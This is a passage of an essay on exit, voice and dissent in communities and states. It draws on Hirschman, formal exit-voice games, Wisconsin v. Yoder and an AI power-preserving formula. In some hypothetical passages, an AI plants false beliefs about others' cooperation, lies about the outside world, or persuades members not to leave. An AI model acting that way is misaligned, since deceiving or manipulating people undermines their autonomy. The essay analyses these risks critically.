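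Not all of this loss is a wrong to the person who leaves. If Miriam could secure 16 outcomes inside the community with the assistant and 4 outside without it, she would lose 2 bits by leaving. But if she could already secure 4 outside before the assistant arrived, the community has made staying better without making leaving worse, like the employer in Kukathas's example who raises someone's pay.

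The case is different if the assistant has reduced what she can do outside. After ten years she may never have dealt with a bank or a tax office herself, and the town's clinic may have no record of her because the community kept it. If this leaves her with only 2 outcomes outside, her power there has fallen from 2 bits to 1. Comparing life inside with life outside would not distinguish this case from the first, since the gap can grow either because she can do more inside or because she can do less outside. An individual floor would have to measure what she could do after leaving, without the shared system.

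Miriam's data resemble what Abramitzky calls a sunk contribution, something a member puts in early and cannot take out. Her corrections have improved the assistant for everyone, much as a kibbutz member's work improves a common orchard. But the community can give her a copy of her medical file and keep its own, which it could not do with an orchard, so the Hutterites' objection that a payout would force them to sell land does not apply. The practical difficulty is that many of her records also concern other people, such as a chat about her sister's illness, which belongs to the sister as much as to Miriam.

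Barry's categories help sort the other costs. Losing the assistant's knowledge of community life is mostly an intrinsic cost, because a tool that plans the festivals is of little use to someone who no longer attends them. If her friends tell their own assistants to decline her calls, the cost is associative. If the administrator sets everyone's assistant to block her without asking them, the cost looks external, because the group has taken over a choice that was each member's to make. Withholding her savings, her certificates or the password to an account in her name also looks like an external cost. Some countries already have laws that let certain people, such as victims of abuse on a shared phone plan, separate their accounts.

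If Miriam is given a copy of her data, the community still has its own. It could use that data to predict where she is likely to go next, which a kibbutz can't do with a leaver's house. The assistant may still have information about whom she trusts, what frightens her and which arguments have changed her mind before. A community that wanted her to return, or to keep quiet about it, could use the assistant to work out what to write to her.

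## Leaving and speaking up

Miriam might decide that she would lose too much by leaving and complain to the community instead. Whether other members listen may depend on whether they think she could still leave. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is the best-known account of how leaving and complaining affect each other.

### How exit can strengthen voice or drain it

Hirschman considered how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state they depend on performs worse. They can leave, or they can stay and demand improvements. He thought his fellow economists neglected the second option. Milton Friedman had proposed vouchers so that parents could express their views about a school by moving their children to another one, and Hirschman replied that the direct way to express a view is to state it. A complaint also gives more information than a departure. If three families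 leave a community in one year, its elders learn that something is wrong but may blame house prices when the real reason is the school.

In Hirschman's account, loyalty is an attachment that makes a dissatisfied member hesitate to leave, which gives voice time to work. He explained in a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, that he had generally thought of exit as involving no loss except where loyalty was present. That is a reasonable assumption about someone switching brands of soap, but not about someone who may lose her home and relatives. Brian Barry objected that a member who stays doesn't have to speak up, and loyalty may make her keep quiet.

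The possibility of exit makes complaints more forceful, because leaders know that members may leave if their complaints are ignored. But it also lets the people most likely to complain leave instead. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality are often the first to pay for a private one. The school then loses the people who could have explained what was wrong, and if its budget doesn't depend on them, it has little reason to improve.

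Suppose that 100 adults in a community vote on whether girls may stay in school after the age of fourteen, and 45 are in favour. The reformers need six more votes for a majority. If the 15 keenest reformers move away, only 30 of the remaining 85 adults are in favour, and they need 13 more. The reformers probably lose more than votes, since those who leave may include their best speakers, just as the people who left the kibbutzim tended to be the more educated and skilled.

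Leaders can exploit the freedom to leave to weaken dissent. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their critics to go into voluntary exile, and that neighbouring countries were generous with asylum. He thought one could almost call the arrangement a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". A community's elders may therefore be happy to let members leave, as long as only their critics do.

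### East Germany in 1989

In East Germany, protest grew when leaving suddenly became easier, the opposite of what we would expect if exit mainly weakened voice. The communist government had built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop its citizens from leaving. In May 1989, Hungary began to open its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans left by that route over the following months. At the same time, growing crowds demonstrated in Leipzig, East Berlin and other cities, and in November the authorities opened the Wall.

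At first, the people who wanted to leave and those who wanted reform were separate groups. *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* quotes Hirschman's description of the crowd outside a Leipzig church, where people waiting for permission to emigrate chanted "We want out". On 4 September, one person shouted back "I'm staying here", and a week later a crowd was chanting "We're staying here". When Hirschman interviewed activists in Leipzig in 1992, some said they had meant that they were staying although they didn't like it, and others that the government would not get rid of them.

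In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that these events followed a more complex pattern than he had described in 1970. People had mostly experienced exit and voice as alternatives, but here flight and protest together brought down the regime. He credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, with pointing out the contradiction. He also cited an earlier case in which exit and voice worked together. After an 1880 law imposed duties on Cuban slave owners, many slaves won their freedom by taking their masters to court for breaching those duties. The historian Rebecca Scott calls this "voice in pursuit of exit".

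The departures probably encouraged protest by showing people who had kept their discontent to themselves how many others shared it. They probably also gave those who wanted to stay a reason to demand changes before their doctors and colleagues had all gone. The Wall had kept most of the regime's critics in the country for 28 years, so many were still there to march when the border opened.

East Germany was an unusual case, though. West Germany treated East Germans as its own citizens, so those who left could settle in a richer country where people spoke their language. Few dissenters can count on that. The East German government also badly needed the people who were leaving.

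*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) describes a collapse that surprised many specialists because they had not recognised how unstable the regime was.

### A game between a member and her group

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's idea into a game between a government and a citizen. The same structure can describe a community and one of its members. Before the game starts, the community takes something worth 1 from the member, such as part of her savings or a freedom. She can leave, protest or submit. If she protests, the community either gives way or ignores her. If it ignores her, she can still leave or stay.

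In the payoffs, $E$ is what she gets by leaving, $c$ is what she loses by protesting, and $L$ is what the group gains if she stays.

| What happens | She gets | The group gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | $E$ | $1$ |
| She submits | $0$ | $1+L$ |
| She protests and the group gives way | $1-c$ | $L$ |
| She protests, the group ignores her, she leaves | $E-c$ | $1$ |
| She protests, the group ignores her, she stays | $-c$ | $1+L$ |

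Clark and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last move, because each player has to consider what the other will do next. Suppose that leaving is worth 0.4 to a member and protesting costs her 0.2. If the group ignores her protest, she gets 0.2 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she will leave. The group knows this, so it must choose between keeping what it took, worth 1, and returning it to keep her, worth $L$. It gives way only if $L$ is greater than 1.

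If her membership is worth 1.5 to the group, the group gives way, because it prefers 1.5 to 1. She gets the benefit back, minus the burden of protesting, which leaves her with 0.8. Leaving would give her half that, so she protests.

If her membership is worth only 0.5 to the group, the group would rather keep the 1 and let her go. She can foresee that protesting first and leaving afterwards would give her 0.2, while leaving at once gives her 0.4, so she leaves without saying anything. Her option to leave is as good as before, but it no longer gives her any influence.

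Now suppose she has nowhere to go. Leaving is worth −0.5 to her, so she stays even if the group ignores her protest. With $L$ at 1.5, the group gets 2.5 by ignoring her and 1.5 by giving way. With $L$ at 10, it gets 11 by ignoring her and 10 by giving way. However much the group needs her, it has no reason to give way, because she stays in either case.

The draining effect that worried Hirschman also appears in the game. If leaving is worth 0.9 to a member and a successful protest is worth 0.8, she leaves, even though the group would have given in to a protest. Clark and colleagues use this to explain why rich people under repressive governments often emigrate instead of forcing the government to back down.

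In a longer version, the group first decides whether to take anything from a member. If it needs her and she could leave, it takes nothing, because it knows how she would respond. She has a lot of power and never has to complain. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, an inconspicuous Swedish family who reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s, and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". Powerless members are silent too, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how well a group treats its members.

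Influence of this kind isn't necessarily just. The benefit the group took from her might have been an unfair privilege, in which case the group may be right to ignore her.

### When an AI does her work

A new AI system could cause the fall from 1.5 to 0.5. Suppose the member keeps the community's accounts and teaches its children, and this work makes up two thirds of her value to the group. If an AI takes over the work, her remaining value is her company, her vote and perhaps the good name the community earns by keeping its members. The elders then have less reason to give way when she objects, even though they may not dislike her and she may be as free to leave as ever. This is an inference from the game, and nobody appears to have tested it with a real community.

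A member can still protect small things. The group backs down when her membership is worth more to it than what it took, so a member worth 0.5 to the group can defend something worth 0.3 if she would really leave over it. As the AI learns to do more of her work, her membership becomes less valuable to the group and she can defend less.

Other members can partly make up for this. If three friends, each also worth 0.5, credibly threaten to leave with her, the group would lose 2 to keep 1, so it will give way. This works only while the group singles her out. If it takes a benefit worth 1 from each of the four, it gains 4 and risks losing 2, so it can ignore them all. When everyone faces the same loss, members who are easy to replace gain nothing by threatening to leave together, unless the group needs a minimum number of people to function.

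They may even have no reason to organise in the first place. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, has members and leaders divide something worth 1. If the members leave, they get $q_C$ and the leaders get $q_L$. Unorganised members get an offer just good enough to keep them, which is $q_C$. Organised members bargain, share the gain from staying together equally with the leaders, and get $(1+q_C-q_L)/2$. They organise only if the cost of doing so, $w$, is less than what they gain:

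$$w < \frac{1-q_C-q_L}{2}.$$

With a cost of 0.2, three cases come out as follows.

| | Without organising | After bargaining | Do they organise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is bad for both ($q_C = 0.2$, $q_L = 0.2$) | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes, and they keep 0.3 after the cost |
| Members have a better way out ($q_C = 0.6$, $q_L = 0.2$) | 0.6 | 0.7 | No, they settle for 0.6 |
| Leaders can manage without them ($q_C = 0.2$, $q_L = 0.7$) | 0.2 | 0.25 | No, they settle for 0.2 |

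When members have a better way out, they speak up less, as Hirschman feared, but they are also better off. In the third case, where the leaders can manage without the members, the members speak up just as little and are worse off than in the first case. A group whose AI does most of its work would be close to this third case.

Gehlbach also finds that leaders typically have a reason to suppress voice but may or may not want to suppress exit. Suppressing exit lets them offer their members less, but it also makes the members more likely to organise. He treats one kind of loyalty, a reluctance to leave, as a tax on exit. This reluctance may lead members to speak up, but it never leaves them better off, because the leaders can exploit it. Loyalty that makes it easier to fight for change can help members.

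AI may also weaken members by what it reveals about them. In Clark and colleagues' game, a member who can't leave has some protection if the group needs her and isn't sure that she is stuck, because it may give in rather than risk losing her. They advise such members not to reveal that they can't leave. An AI that reads members' bank statements and messages could show the elders that she has forty dollars and no friends in town. If the group needs a member, the same system could strengthen her position by showing the elders that she has a job offer elsewhere.

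### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. States, economies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have needed people to function. A government that depends on its citizens to earn, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI does this work, the government loses that reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose influence gradually, and perhaps irreversibly, without any AI system seizing power.

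Clark and colleagues describe something comparable in countries with oil or copper, though they do not discuss AI. They expect democracy to be less likely to emerge where the government gets most of its money from such resources, because it has less need to bargain with taxpayers. They argue that this depends on the share of government revenue that comes from resources, not on the size of the deposits.

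Their tax version of the game shows how this could work. A government has raised a citizen's yearly tax from 20 to 40, and she threatens to stop working there. If it backs down, it collects 20 every year. If it refuses, it collects 40 once and then nothing. Suppose it values each year's income at 80 per cent of the previous year's. Backing down is then worth $20/(1-0.8) = 100$, against 40 for refusing, so it backs down. Now suppose an AI can take over her job when she leaves, and the state collects 20 a year from it. Refusing is then worth 120, with 40 from the first year and 80 from later years, so the government can ignore her threat. The same holds whenever the AI brings in more than 15 a year. The figures and the AI are additions to the original game.

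One objection is that countries with established democratic institutions can cope with such income. Clark and colleagues point out that resource money did not undermine democracy in Norway, Canada, Britain or the United States, because it arrived after the institutions were in place. This is good evidence that a windfall alone doesn't destroy a democracy. But most Norwegians went on working and paying taxes after the discovery of oil, so the government still needed their labor and money. Widespread automation would reduce that need as well.

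Elected governments also need votes, and an AI has no vote. The law can therefore make people valuable to their rulers even when their labour is not. But somebody has to uphold the law. Officials and soldiers have sometimes refused to help a government that ignored an election result, and their refusal matters less if machines can do their jobs. Distributing shares in AI companies widely would give citizens an income that does not depend on work, but it would face the same problem if the state could confiscate the shares.

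A more hopeful objection is that AI could help citizens notice what is happening and organise against it, since people could use their own assistants to read budgets, draft complaints and find allies. Martin, in *Spillovers from Voice and Exit*, gives a reason to doubt that this would help everyone equally. Listeners have limited time, so one person's influence partly reduces another's, and rival speakers can get into an arms race. He gives examples such as campaign spending, where one candidate's budget tends to rise with the other's, but he does not test the theory. If everyone's AI writes to the same council, the council will probably not read most of the letters, and whoever has the best system may win. The argument by Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) about unequal access to AI agents supports the same doubt.

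No country has yet replaced its citizens' work with AI, so there is no direct evidence of what a government would do in that case. The argument is strongest as an explanation of why the government would lose a reason to listen to its citizens. It is weaker as a forecast of what the government would do, because governments also act from habit, law and conviction, which the game leaves out.

### Can people without a way out make themselves heard?

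Schoppa (2022), in *Taking Voice Seriously*, disputes the claim that speaking up has no force unless people can leave. He argues that Clark and colleagues reach this conclusion because their game assumes that everyone is fully informed, that one side can gain only what the other loses, and that people can already act together. In his view, having no way out often makes people organise. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, for example, nobody can do without it, and people who have never protested may join in once they see others protesting. Close-knit neighbourhoods, which form where people rarely move away, make this easier.

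Rulers may also listen because they lack information. Schoppa cites Ahmed and Stasavage, who found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to tell how much tax peasants could bear. Even a greedy ruler wants to avoid taking the grain people need for next year's sowing, and a council could warn him in time.

Schoppa concludes that leaders respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. In between, people's threats to leave are too weak, but they have enough of an alternative that they don't organise. If he is right, a reform that makes leaving only slightly easier could reduce members' influence. He concedes that his argument doesn't settle the matter and calls for experiments and observational studies.

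His examples show that people who can't leave sometimes still have power, but the rulers in those examples need something from their subjects, such as next year's taxes, their votes or an absence of riots. A group whose AI can farm the land and guard the gates would need these less, and an AI that monitors harvests might also replace the council. A dissenter in such a group could lose her influence at both ends of Schoppa's scale.

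### Exit as a democratic power

The political theorist Mark Warren defends exit in *Voting with Your Feet* (2011). He says democratic theorists tend to see it as a threat to common loyalties and have concentrated on giving everyone a voice. That can work in a town meeting, but in a large organisation the people who get heard are those with education, time and contacts, and the rest usually stay silent. If ordinary people could easily switch to another provider, leaders would have a reason to seek them out and ask what they want.

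Rich people can already leave by hiring a private tutor or moving to a better district. Warren therefore wants governments to fund and organise choice for everyone, for example with vouchers for schools or health care. His proposal addresses the unfairness in Clark and colleagues' game, where people have influence if they have money or skills to take elsewhere. Applied to dissenters, it suggests giving each member the means to leave, so that elders have to consider the laundry worker as well as the engineer.

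Schoppa doubts that the providers would care. A health insurer with 100,000 customers hardly notices when one leaves, especially if another takes her place. Many towns also have only one or two hospitals. This is a serious problem for Warren when groups can use AI. A voucher improves a member's alternatives, which is $E$ in the game, but doesn't raise $L$. If the group no longer needs her, it will let her leave with the voucher unless it loses money with each departure. A public grant that follows the member would make the group lose money when she leaves, but it would also give the elders a reason to make leaving harder.

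Even then, the voucher does her some good, because a member who gets 0.7 by leaving is better off than one who gets 0.4. Help with leaving can protect her from the group even when it can't give her influence over the group.

### What happens to those who stay

Martin argues that when some people can leave an organisation, others benefit too, including those who can't. The possibility of leaving puts pressure on the organisation to treat people well, and it often can't limit improvements to those who might go. Each departure can also make the next one easier, because leavers build communities that others can join. In the mid-nineteenth century, several American states and territories gave married women more control over their property, partly to attract women they needed as settlers and workers. Women who already lived there and couldn't move away gained the same rights.

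The bargaining power of members who can leave helps their neighbours only if the group has to treat everyone alike. If a kibbutz improves its dining hall to keep its engineers, the laundry workers benefit too, but they gain nothing if it pays the engineers more instead. An AI could predict who is likely to leave, which would make it easier for leaders to make concessions only to those people, as some companies offer discounts to customers who are about to cancel. Their bargaining power would then no longer help their neighbours. This too is an inference, and it concerns influence over the group's decisions, not the protection from arbitrary power that a member gains by being able to leave herself.

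The case against relying on exit is that it helps the people who leave and makes those who stay worse off. As reformers leave, the 30 in the community of 100 become a smaller minority, and the daughters of those who stay still can't go to school after fourteen. Leaders who have lost their critics may become stricter. If the state thinks its duty ends once people can leave, it has no plan for those who stay.

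Hirschman left Germany as a young man after Hitler came to power. Heins (2020) quotes him as saying that most of the young emigrated and left a severely weakened Jewish community behind. Heins also quotes him as saying that the true origin of his book might be "a carefully repressed sense of guilt". Hirschman added that the guilt seemed intellectually absurd, since nobody could have used voice effectively by then, whether they left or stayed.

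He was right that nobody had a duty to remain in Germany for the sake of the others. Departures can harm the people who stay, but that is a poor reason to make leaving harder, because doing so would use the dissenter to reform a group that mistreats her. It is a better reason to keep helping those who stay. A woman who has left can still send her sister money or tell a newspaper what goes on at the school, provided the community's system lets her messages through.

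## Members who are not in a position to choose

Arguments about exit and voice mostly assume an adult who knows what she wants and can act on it. A right to leave does little for members who don't fit that description. A thirteen-year-old can't decide on her own to move out, and a man who needs help to get out of bed can leave only if somebody takes him. Other members could leave tomorrow, but their upbringing has made the idea unthinkable.

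### The Amish children of Green County

The best-known case on children in a religious community is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers from Amish churches kept their children home after the eighth grade because they believed high school would endanger the children's salvation and their own. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were 15, and Vernon Yutzy was 14. A county court fined each father five dollars.

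The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It accepted expert testimony that compulsory high school could destroy the Amish community, and that Amish teenagers learned farming and housekeeping well through practice. It reasoned that one or two more years in a classroom would add little for children who were going to live on Amish farms. Wisconsin objected that some of them would leave and be badly prepared. The majority called this "highly speculative" and saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members.

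Two other opinions in the same case contain such evidence. Justice White, who agreed with the result, cited testimony that many children leave the faith when they come of age. Justice Douglas cited a loss of 30 per cent in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. Given these figures, the majority should have taken those who leave more seriously. Its argument that hard-working people with practical skills would find jobs was better, at least in 1972. White added that he would have seen the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling.

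Douglas wrote a partial dissent because the majority had weighed only the parents' interests against the state's. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut and would have to break with the Amish tradition, and he wanted the courts to ask the children. He agreed with the ruling on Frieda's father because she had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of school. He dissented from the rulings on Barbara's and Vernon's fathers because no court had heard from either child. The majority replied that Wisconsin, in prosecuting the parents, had never claimed that they were keeping a child out of school against her wishes, and it left that situation for a future case.

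The kind of hearing Douglas wanted would have helped a child who already wished to go to high school, though a fourteen-year-old may not dare to contradict her father in court. It would have done little for a child who turned down high school without ever having seen what it offered.

The U.S. Supreme Court has since extended the parents' side of *Yoder*. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), parents in Maryland wanted to take their young children out of lessons that used storybooks about sexuality and gender. The majority granted them a preliminary injunction and said that *Yoder* stated a general principle, not a special rule for the Amish. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that mere exposure to contrary beliefs does not violate anyone's religious freedom, Religion News Service reported. The majority reasoned in part that young children tend to accept a teacher's moral messages without question.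 That is plausible, but it applies equally to a teacher the parents have chosen. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a child cannot invoke it against her parents as they can against the school.

### The right to an open future

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a theory that fits Douglas's worry. A child cannot yet use some of her rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a spouse, so adults hold them in trust for her. They can violate such a right years before she could exercise it, much as a trustee can spend an heir's money before the heir comes of age. Feinberg thought an education that prepares a child for only one way of life violates these rights, because she should reach adulthood with as many opportunities open to her as possible.

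Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, treats *Yoder* as a test case of what happens to a 15-year-old who has no right to decide on her education. But nobody knows what Barbara Miller would have decided. Feinberg's right to an open future would protect her even if she had wanted to leave school, because it belongs to the adult she would become.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, nearly all countries, though not the United States, have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's best interests a primary consideration. The Convention also gives weight to a child's own views according to her age and maturity, which is close to what Douglas asked for.

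One objection to a child's right to an open future is that nobody can keep every future open. The philosopher Claudia Mills pointed out that choices about a child's time always close something off, since hours spent on the violin can't be spent swimming. A child who samples five religions never finds out what it is like to grow up inside one. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that no such distinctive right exists, and that the justified claims made in its name rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. He may well be right, but a girl whose parents never let her learn to read has a complaint whether or not the right exists.

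Parents and communities also have a positive case for passing on their way of life. The political theorist William Galston defends "expressive liberty", the freedom to live by one's deepest convictions, and for many people raising children in those convictions is a large part of that freedom. A community that cannot pass on its way of life will die out, and then nobody's children can choose it, including those who would have. The Amish can add that they baptise people only in late adolescence, when the young accept the rules voluntarily. These are good reasons to let parents teach a faith, but poor reasons to let them withhold whatever a grown child would need to reject it.

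An AI built to protect human power would have to weigh a child's present against her future, and how well it protects her depends on how much weight it gives to later years. Heitzig and Potham's formula includes future power but gives less weight to each later step. Suppose each step is a year. If the weight falls by 5 per cent a year, a five-year-old's situation at twenty gets 46 per cent of the weight of her situation today. At 20 per cent a year, that share drops to about 3.5 per cent, and the AI has little reason to object to an upbringing that leaves her with few choices as an adult.

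### When someone else has to carry out the exit

A man with a severe physical disability may know where he wants to live but still need someone to pack his things, drive him there and find new carers. Permission to leave is almost useless to him without a person who will act on his decision and does not take orders from the group.

The American case *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999) shows how this can go wrong even without a hostile community. Two women with mental illness and intellectual disabilities were living in a state hospital in Georgia, and one stayed for nearly three years after the professionals treating her agreed that she could live outside it. The Supreme Court ruled that keeping people in institutions without good reason is discrimination, but it made the state's duty depend on professional judgment and available resources. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities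 (2006) goes further by giving disabled people the same right as others to choose where and with whom they live.

The goal-based count of power reflects this dependence because it includes other people's behaviour. If the man can move only through a carer who acts on his request half the time, the move counts as 0.25 of a reliable option. Adding a second carer who is just as unreliable, but acts independently of the first, raises his chance of moving to 75 per cent, and the move then counts as 0.56 of a reliable option. If both carers answer to the same elder, they will probably refuse together, and the second adds almost nothing.

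Some people with profound intellectual disabilities cannot form or express a wish to leave. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha had such disabilities, argued that theories of justice built around independent adults leave out both these people and those who care for them. For someone like Sesha, exit could mean that a person outside the group who knows her well regularly considers whether she would do better elsewhere. That person would have to go by signs such as distress, weight loss or obvious pleasure. This is a judgment about her interests, and it can be wrong, for example when a relative who dislikes the community's religion sees suffering in its worship where there is none.

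AI could help here by letting a man who cannot speak say what he wants, provided the community does not control the device. A less obvious difficulty is that an AI may offer fewer options to someone it expects to make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham prove that an AI following their formula does this in a simple model. With $\zeta = 2$, if the AI estimates that a person is four times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, it offers her about three options, and if it estimates twenty times, it offers about nineteen.

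A short list of choices helps someone whom a long one would confuse. But a community that underrates its disabled members, or its girls, could end up with an AI that gives them three choices each, and they would have little chance to show that they could handle more. This is an inference from the formula, and Heitzig and Potham did not test it.

### Wants that the group has shaped

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink, without a person noticing, to fit what she can get. He contrasted them with deliberate adjustment, as when someone with a bad knee gives up dancing and decides to enjoy teaching it.

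Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue that satisfaction is a bad measure of how people are doing. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Martha Nussbaum described women in Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently. She concluded that a government should aim at a list of central capabilities rather than at what people say they want.

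This reasoning can discredit anybody. If contentment in a restricted life is a symptom of having adapted to it, nothing a contented member says can count in her community's favour. The philosopher Uma Narayan discussed a community of veiled Sufi women in Delhi who found the veil uncomfortable and resented the limits on their education. They also valued the standing that veiling gave them, and they knew what they would lose by giving it up. They had struck a bargain with their circumstances, and an outsider who treated them as dupes would have missed most of what they thought. Nussbaum's list leaves room for such women, since it guarantees that people can do certain things and lets them decline, as a person with enough food may choose to fast.

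Elster offered a test that does not require judging a woman's beliefs. If she is free to do something else, and knows it, then necessity did not shape her wish to carry on as before. A member passes the test if she stays even though she could leave, live decently and say how she would go about it. Realistic exit therefore also matters because it makes a contented member's word more credible. However, Elster warned that such a wish may still come from some other disreputable source. For example, somebody may have talked her into it.

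### Counting options that nobody wants

Measuring power without regard to what people want avoids part of this dispute. Suppose a contented member has four possible outcomes, including leaving, which she does not want to do. The table compares three descriptions of her position. The influence count is the older, channel-based measure of empowerment.

| Her situation | Her satisfaction | Influence count | Goal-based count |
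|---|---|---|---|
| She could leave and knows how | Full | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| She could leave, but would find the way only one time in ten | Full | 2 bits | 1.59 bits |
| She cannot leave | Full | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

A survey of her satisfaction would not distinguish the three cases. Both counts fall when someone locks the door, although she never tries it. They differ when she doesn't know about the door, because the influence count covers every way she might act, including ways that would never occur to her. Heitzig and Potham's count starts from a model of how she would actually behave if she had a given goal. A member who has never heard of the bus would not take it even if she badly wanted to leave, so hiding the bus lowers this second count almost as much as cancelling it.

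That protection depends on who writes the model, because an AI that assumed every member could find the bus would report 2 bits for each member, including those who couldn't.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle course, in which the AI gradually learns which goals people have and gives those more weight. This would make the AI more helpful for most purposes, but for a contented member it would bring back the problem Sen described. The AI would learn that she never wants to leave and give leaving a weight near zero. It could then prevent her from leaving with almost no loss to its score.

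### An AI that teaches or advises

Some AI systems already have a built-in outlook. Magisterium AI answers questions using Catholic Church documents, and since 2023 China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". No published study appears to follow children who grew up with such a system, or to measure whether it makes members less likely to leave. The closest good evidence is about how well AI persuades adult strangers.

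Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about fourteen minutes with either an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

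The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, they moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

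The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A member who relies on a community's AI for information about the outside world would probably not notice if some of it were wrong.

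In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, which involved real donations to charity, AI had raised far more than professional fundraisers, but that effect had also disappeared by the follow-up.

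This is reassuring about a single conversation, but it is weak evidence about an upbringing. The participants were adult volunteers, the persuaders were strangers to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that repeated conversations still need to be tested. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI doesn't tire and can come back as often as works best. A ten-minute talk every day from the age of five to fifteen would be about 3,650 talks. The leftover 1.9 points can't simply be multiplied by that number, since the scale ends at 100, and it is unknown whether the effects add up, level off or provoke a teenager into believing the opposite.

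I expect surroundings to matter a lot. The participants went back to lives where they heard many other views, which may be why most of the effect wore off. A closed community could keep those views out. But children learn from people they love, and a grandmother who quietly disagrees may influence them more than a very fluent tutor.

Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI, even though it aims to increase everyone's power, could give people false beliefs about one another when accurate ones would make cooperation harder. For example, it might let each member think that all the others are happy to keep paying into the common fund. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI predicts.

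### A community that nobody wants to leave

Imagine a community of 2,000 people that anyone may leave. Those who go receive their savings and papers, and a bus runs to the nearest town every morning. The elders instruct a single AI, which teaches the children from the age of four and advises the adults. When members begin to have doubts, the AI talks to them for as long as they like, and nobody has left for good in forty years.

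Kukathas could not object, because no one holds these members by force and, by his standard, they acquiesce. What Barry calls external costs would not apply either, because the community takes nothing from members who leave.

Suppose first that the AI lies to members about the town, saying it is full of murderers. Baccarini and Perhat could then object as they did in the case of the judge with the hidden evidence. The goal-based count would also fall, because someone who wanted a quiet life elsewhere would not take the bus to get it.

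The harder case is an AI that says nothing false but argues for staying better than anyone nearby can argue for leaving. Elster's idea of adaptation doesn't apply, because the members can leave and know they can. Feinberg could object on behalf of the children, whose tutor settles their convictions before they are old enough to examine them, but not on behalf of an adult who joined at thirty. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes the ability to form a view of a good life and reflect critically on it, so she could object if members had lost that ability, but not merely because they all reach the same conclusion.

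If a woman sets out for the bus and the AI persuades her to stay, the goal-based formula does not settle how to count it. One programmer may record a change of goal, so that she loses no power, while another may record a failed attempt to leave, so that she loses nearly all of that option.

I think the republican objection is the best one, because it does not depend on anyone's wants being false. The elders can change the AI's instructions at any time. If they decide next year that members should accept longer hours or obey their husbands, the AI will start arguing for that and will probably persuade them. Ordinarily, the fear of losing members would restrain the elders. Here they can expect the AI to talk people out of leaving, so the freedom to leave no longer protects those who stay.

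An AI under central instruction removes a source of dissent that exists when people do the preaching. Human preachers get tired, disagree with one another and sometimes lose their faith, and some of the most effective dissenters have been clergy. This counts against a reply that a defender could make, that churches and families have always persuaded their members and an AI differs only in degree.

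Members could live without the AI for a year to find out how much of their loyalty depends on it. Giving them an outside company's assistant instead would be a worse test, since that assistant may be persuasive too. If adults who joined at thirty still wanted to stay afterward, there would be little left to object to in their case. The same result would show less about people who had learned from the AI since they were four, because they would be judging the AI by values it had taught them.

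## Protecting one member's power against gains to many others

A child, or an adult who can't leave the group without help, needs the other members to let her keep some power even when they would gain by taking it. Designers could write that protection into the objective of an AI that serves the whole group. The most detailed proposal is Heitzig and Potham's formula, which gives more weight to the people with the least power. How well it protects a dissenter depends mainly on one setting and on the size of her group.

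### How the formula combines people

The formula starts with the goal-based count of each person's power and combines everyone's results into a single score,

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is the inequality aversion, a number above zero that the designer chooses.

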